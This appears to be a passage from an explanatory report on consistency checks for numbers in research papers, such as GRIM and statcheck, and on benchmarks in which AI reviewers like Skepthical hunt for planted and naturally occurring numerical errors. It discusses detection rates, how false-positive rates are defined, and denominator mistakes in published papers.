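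The test has the same limits as the check on percentages. With averages given to two decimals, it can't reject anything once there are 100 or more answers. Averaging several questions per person reaches this limit with fewer people. If 25 people answer five questions each, there are 125 answers, and the possible averages are only 0.008 apart. Coarser rounding also hides errors. The impossible 6.98 would have passed if it had been reported as 7.0.

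Rounding also creates borderline cases. Some software rounds 5/8, or 0.625, to 0.62 and some to 0.63, so the original procedure accepts either. A failed test doesn't prove that the average is wrong. If two people skipped the question and the report gives only the full number of participants, a correct average can look impossible. A's two blank runs make the 75% look impossible in the same way.

A related program, statcheck, recomputes p-values (a common measure of statistical evidence) from the test results printed beside them. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), researchers ran it on about 250,000 p-values, and around half of the papers had at least one that didn't match its test result. *Beyond fabrication*, which is about papers written by AI agents, also points out that such checks test whether the numbers in a paper agree with one another, but not whether the experiment in question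 produced them. If the writer of the test report had copied "9 of 12, 75%" from the results of an earlier version of agent A, every check so far would pass.

### Getting the numbers out of the text

Before a program can compare each percentage with its group size, something has to find both numbers, and language models are an obvious candidate. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe a system that grades medical papers by combining fixed rules with language models, and name GRIM and statcheck as existing fixed-rule checks. Their measurements suggest that extraction would be the weak point of an automated GRIM test.

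In papers reporting trial results, Kurate's extracted value matched the expert label for 38 of 46 participant numbers but only 10 of 16 percentages. If those errors were independent, both inputs to the check would be right only about half the time, and a wrong group size can easily make a correct percentage look impossible. Some mismatches come from the test itself, because 88 of its 120 numerical passages contain more than one number and it isn't always clear which is the right answer.

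Zubeldia and colleagues, whose benchmark of AI peer reviewers appeared in November 2026, built a module that guards against this kind of error. It is part of their own reviewer, Skepthical, and works as follows:

1. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read the paper separately and list numerical statements to check. For each one they must give the kind of check, the number as printed, and a word-for-word passage of at least eight words that contains it.
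2. Software keeps only the statements on which both lists agree in all three respects.
3. A third model, GPT-4.1, receives the passage and the kind of check, but not the number. It has to read the number from the passage, and the software drops the statement if the answer differs.
4. Fixed Python functions do the arithmetic, without a language model.

There are eleven kinds of check, shown here with examples from the test runs.

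| Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstract agrees with the main text | 75% in both places |
| Total of a table row | 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 |
| Total of a table column | 9 + 6 = 15 |
| Percentages that should add up to 100 | 64.3 + 21.4 + 14.3 |
| Percentage of a stated quantity | 75% of 12 runs is 9 |
| Ratio | 75% is 1.25 times 60% |
| Difference | 75 − 60 = 15 points |
| Equal whole numbers | 24 runs in the text and in the table |
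| Constant repeated across the paper | The same time limit per run throughout |
| Rounded value | 64.3% given as 64% |
| Sum that should equal a stated total | 14 + 10 = 24 |

None of these determines whether 12 was the right group. GPT-5.5 then reads the whole paper again, looking for errors that both lists missed and for quantities whose values differ between distant parts of the text. The module labels these findings as not verified by code and discards any whose supporting quotation isn't in the paper.

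### 357 planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues compared Skepthical with other reviewers by planting errors in 15 astrophysics papers from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from 15 July 2026. All the papers were newer than the models' training data and at most 20 pages long. The errors were numerical, mathematical, citation-related, or general, and each type had three levels of severity.

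The researchers made three altered copies of each paper, with one error of each type per copy, so that every combination of type and severity occurred once. That would make 360 errors, but one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the three mathematical ones. There were 45 numerical errors in each field. These are some from the astrophysics papers:

| Severity | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
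| Subtle | A ratio of 0.29–0.34 in the abstract | 0.29–0.35 |
| Subtle | 47,279 galaxies in a table row | 47,269 |
| Clear | About 200 times faster, from 13 hours to 4 minutes | From 13 hours to 6 minutes |
| Blatant | 14 dwarf galaxies in the abstract | 140, although a table lists 14 |
| Blatant | "A substantial fraction" of models is impossible | About 40% impossible, "the remaining 75%" acceptable |

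Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, each run with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and instructions of nearly 6,000 words. Two were Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, with the same two prompts. The other four were Skepthical and three publicly available reviewers. A panel of three models decided whether each review had identified each error.

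The table gives the share of numerical errors each system found, with 95% confidence intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling the papers.

| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 55.8% ± 15 | 55.6% ± 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 79.1% ± 12 | 84.4% ± 11 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 42.2% ± 18 | 42.2% ± 19 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 91.1% ± 7.8 | 86.7% ± 14 |
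| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 80.0% ± 10 | 80.0% ± 10 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 79.5% ± 12 | 91.1% ± 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 13.3% ± 13 | 4.4% ± 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 57.8% ± 18 | 57.8% ± 13 |
| Skepthical | 80.0% ± 11 | 91.1% ± 6.7 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 53.3% ± 12 | not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 6.7% ± 8.9 | 4.4% ± 5.6 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 2.2% ± 3.3 |

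The check on reachable percentages works on this table too. No whole number out of 45 gives 55.8%, since 25/45 is 55.6% and 26/45 is 57.8%. The only group size up to 45 that does is 43, with 24 errors found, and the 79.1% is likewise 34 of 43. Elsewhere the paper counts 169 astrophysics errors for this model instead of 177, which would fit two reviews with four errors each and no recorded verdict. Counting the two missing errors as not found would lower the 79.1% to 34 of 45, or 75.6%. Whether to count missing results as failures is the same choice as for A's two blank runs, but it matters less here because a smaller share of the results is missing.

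### Instructions and tools

Access to code helped only when the instructions told the agent to use it. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read the paper without writing any scripts and found fewer numerical errors than the same model without tools. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 multi-line Python scripts across 60 copies of the astrophysics papers, including the unaltered ones, and its detection rate rose from 42.2% to 91.1%. With so few scripts, it probably found many of the 41 errors by reading rather than by running code.

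When both systems had detailed instructions, tools raised the detection rate on the astrophysics papers by 12 points. Both systems reviewed the same papers, so comparing them paper by paper is more informative than checking whether the intervals for the two rates overlap, which they do. When Zubeldia and colleagues made that comparison, the difference changed sign in only 3.7% of the resamples. On the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer numbers to check, the system with tools found only one more of the 45 errors, which could easily be chance.

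Much of the benefit of the instructions comes from naming what to look for. A 471-word version, which listed the kinds of error with brief examples, brought Claude Opus 4.7 to 86.7% on the astrophysics papers and 79.5% on the machine-learning papers without any tools. But on the astrophysics papers, the share of false flags was 19.3% with this version, compared with 5.2% with the full instructions.

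GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt found every blatant numerical error in both fields, but only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. Its overall detection rate of 80% would be lower on a set of mostly subtle errors.

Skepthical's astrophysics reviews found 36 of the 45 planted numerical errors. Its numerics module identified 27 of them, or 60% of all 45, and the other nine appeared only in other parts of the reviews. The module missed errors mainly because it never selected the statements for a check. Requiring two models to agree keeps misread numbers out, but it probably also leaves out some statements that only one model noticed.

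Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions missed largely different numerical errors in astrophysics. The correlation between their detections was about 0.04, close to the zero expected if they were independent. If they were independent, their miss rates of 20% and 8.9% would multiply, so running both would miss about 2% of the errors. Running both would cost about $4 a paper, compared with about $0.55 for a single model with the same instructions.

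The panel that judged detections may have been slightly generous. For one astrophysics paper, one of the researchers judged the same 132 cases without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. Using the researcher's verdicts lowers the average detection rate on that paper from 34.8% to 31.1%.

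### What the false-positive rate divides by

The benchmark also counts false flags on the unaltered copies of the papers. Its false-positive rate is the number of clearly false flags divided by all flags. Dividing by all flags can make an improvement look like a decline, as it does in GPT-5.5's results on the 15 machine-learning papers.

| | One sentence | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 131 | 69 |
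| Clearly false flags | 12 | 9 |
| False-positive rate | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| False flags per paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An author would have received fewer false flags with the detailed instructions, but the share of flags that were false rose by nearly 4 points. The instructions roughly halved the number of general comments, such as remarks on unclear wording or contradictions between sections. Only about 3% of those comments were false across the leading systems, so cutting them reduced the total number of flags but removed few false ones.

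The usual false alarm rate divides by the number of correct statements. This benchmark doesn't count those and divides by the number of flags instead. If the unaltered papers contained no errors, every flag would be false, and any reviewer that raised even one would score 100%. Most systems score below 10% because the adjudicators judged most flags to be either real problems in the original papers or ambiguous. Ambiguous flags count toward the total but not as false, so a rate of 9% doesn't mean that the other 91% of flags were right.

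These judgments are also less certain than those about detection, and no person checked them. The judges' votes on general comments had correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for their votes on whether a reviewer had found a planted error.

### Planted and natural errors

Testers know the correct answer for an error they planted, but that error may be easier or harder to find than a real mistake. Zubeldia and colleagues' software accepted an edit only if the text to be replaced occurred exactly once, so the right number usually remained elsewhere in the paper, where the reviewer could see the contradiction. If the writers of the test report had counted one pass too many, the same 83% would probably appear in the table, the text and the summary, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

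*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants numerical errors in a similar way. It might change a 2.25-times speed-up to 2.5 times in the abstract but leave 2.25 in the results. Both designs test whether a model notices inconsistent numbers, which is only part of reviewing numbers.

The people who plant the errors also decide how hard the errors are to find. *FLAWS* (2025) filtered out conceptual errors that a model would be likely to find more than about 20% of the time. The same model could score low on that test and high on one with blatant errors.

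An AI reviewer may also notice an error but not act on it. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted seven errors in copies of a student-style project, one per copy. One copy had a headline that contradicted its main finding, and another presented random numbers as real earthquake data. The AI graders gave substantially lower marks only for the invented data. We can't tell from the marks whether they overlooked the other six errors or considered them minor.

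Natural errors are harder to collect because somebody has to find them first. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers pointed out in 353 machine-learning papers, so it leaves out whatever human readers tend to miss.

Early results on errors from published papers were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) lists five sets of results for inconsistent data, in which models found between 0% and 8.4% of the errors in a single attempt. The best set reached 26.7% in four attempts. Zubeldia and colleagues reported much higher rates, but their tests used newer models as well as planted errors, so the comparison can't show how much easier planted errors are to find.

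### Errors that models found in published papers

People have checked some of the errors that models report in published work. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two machine-learning conferences and a journal. One model call looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or calculations, and another was meant to remove false flags. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

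The researchers then examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect results or mislead a reader. The 83.2% may not hold for the whole collection, because the sample included only papers in which the checker had reported a serious mistake. The people confirming the flags had also built the checker.

Mistakes in tables and figures made up 9.3% of the checker's flags, compared with 54.0% for mathematics. In one confirmed case, a paper's text gave 500 optimisation steps while its table gave 1,000. In another, the text said that a dataset had 30 million pairs and that the first 15 million were used for training. Those numbers are consistent with each other, but the dataset has about 0.3 million pairs, and that number could only have come from the model's training.

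False flags often came from converting the papers to text. In one paper, the software dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. Similar preparation errors caused half of the flags in He and colleagues' comparison of claims with tables.

To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them overall and 61.9% of those in tables and figures. If 83.2% of the 4.66 flags per paper are right, the checker finds about 3.9 real mistakes in an average paper. If those are 60% of all the mistakes, the paper has roughly 6.5 in total. That total assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which the researchers didn't test.

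Smaller studies in medicine have also found naturally occurring numerical errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer papers presented their results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both found one of these, a miscalculated percentage. All the models missed a wrong category label in a table and two faulty diagrams, but GPT-5 found three errors that the human had missed.

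*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026) describes how Gemini and GPT models checked 28 cancer treatment guidelines. The models found mistakes in formulas that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk, including one that could classify a high-risk leukaemia patient as low-risk and so change the first treatment.

Two of the papers about finding errors contain denominator errors. *PRISMM-Bench* states that 29 papers, or 7.6%, had more than one inconsistency. But 29 of 353 papers is 8.2%, and the 7.6% comes from dividing 29 by the 384 inconsistencies. The percentage would pass a GRIM-style check against the 353 papers, because 27 of 353 is also 7.6%, so finding the mistake requires dividing the stated 29 by 353.

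*To Err Is Human* states in its abstract that the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. According to the main text, the checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. So 75.8% is the share of proposed fixes that were correct (157/207), and the share of mistakes with a correct fix is 65.4% (157/240). A program that only compares the figures in the abstract and the main text would find 75.8% in both and report no error.
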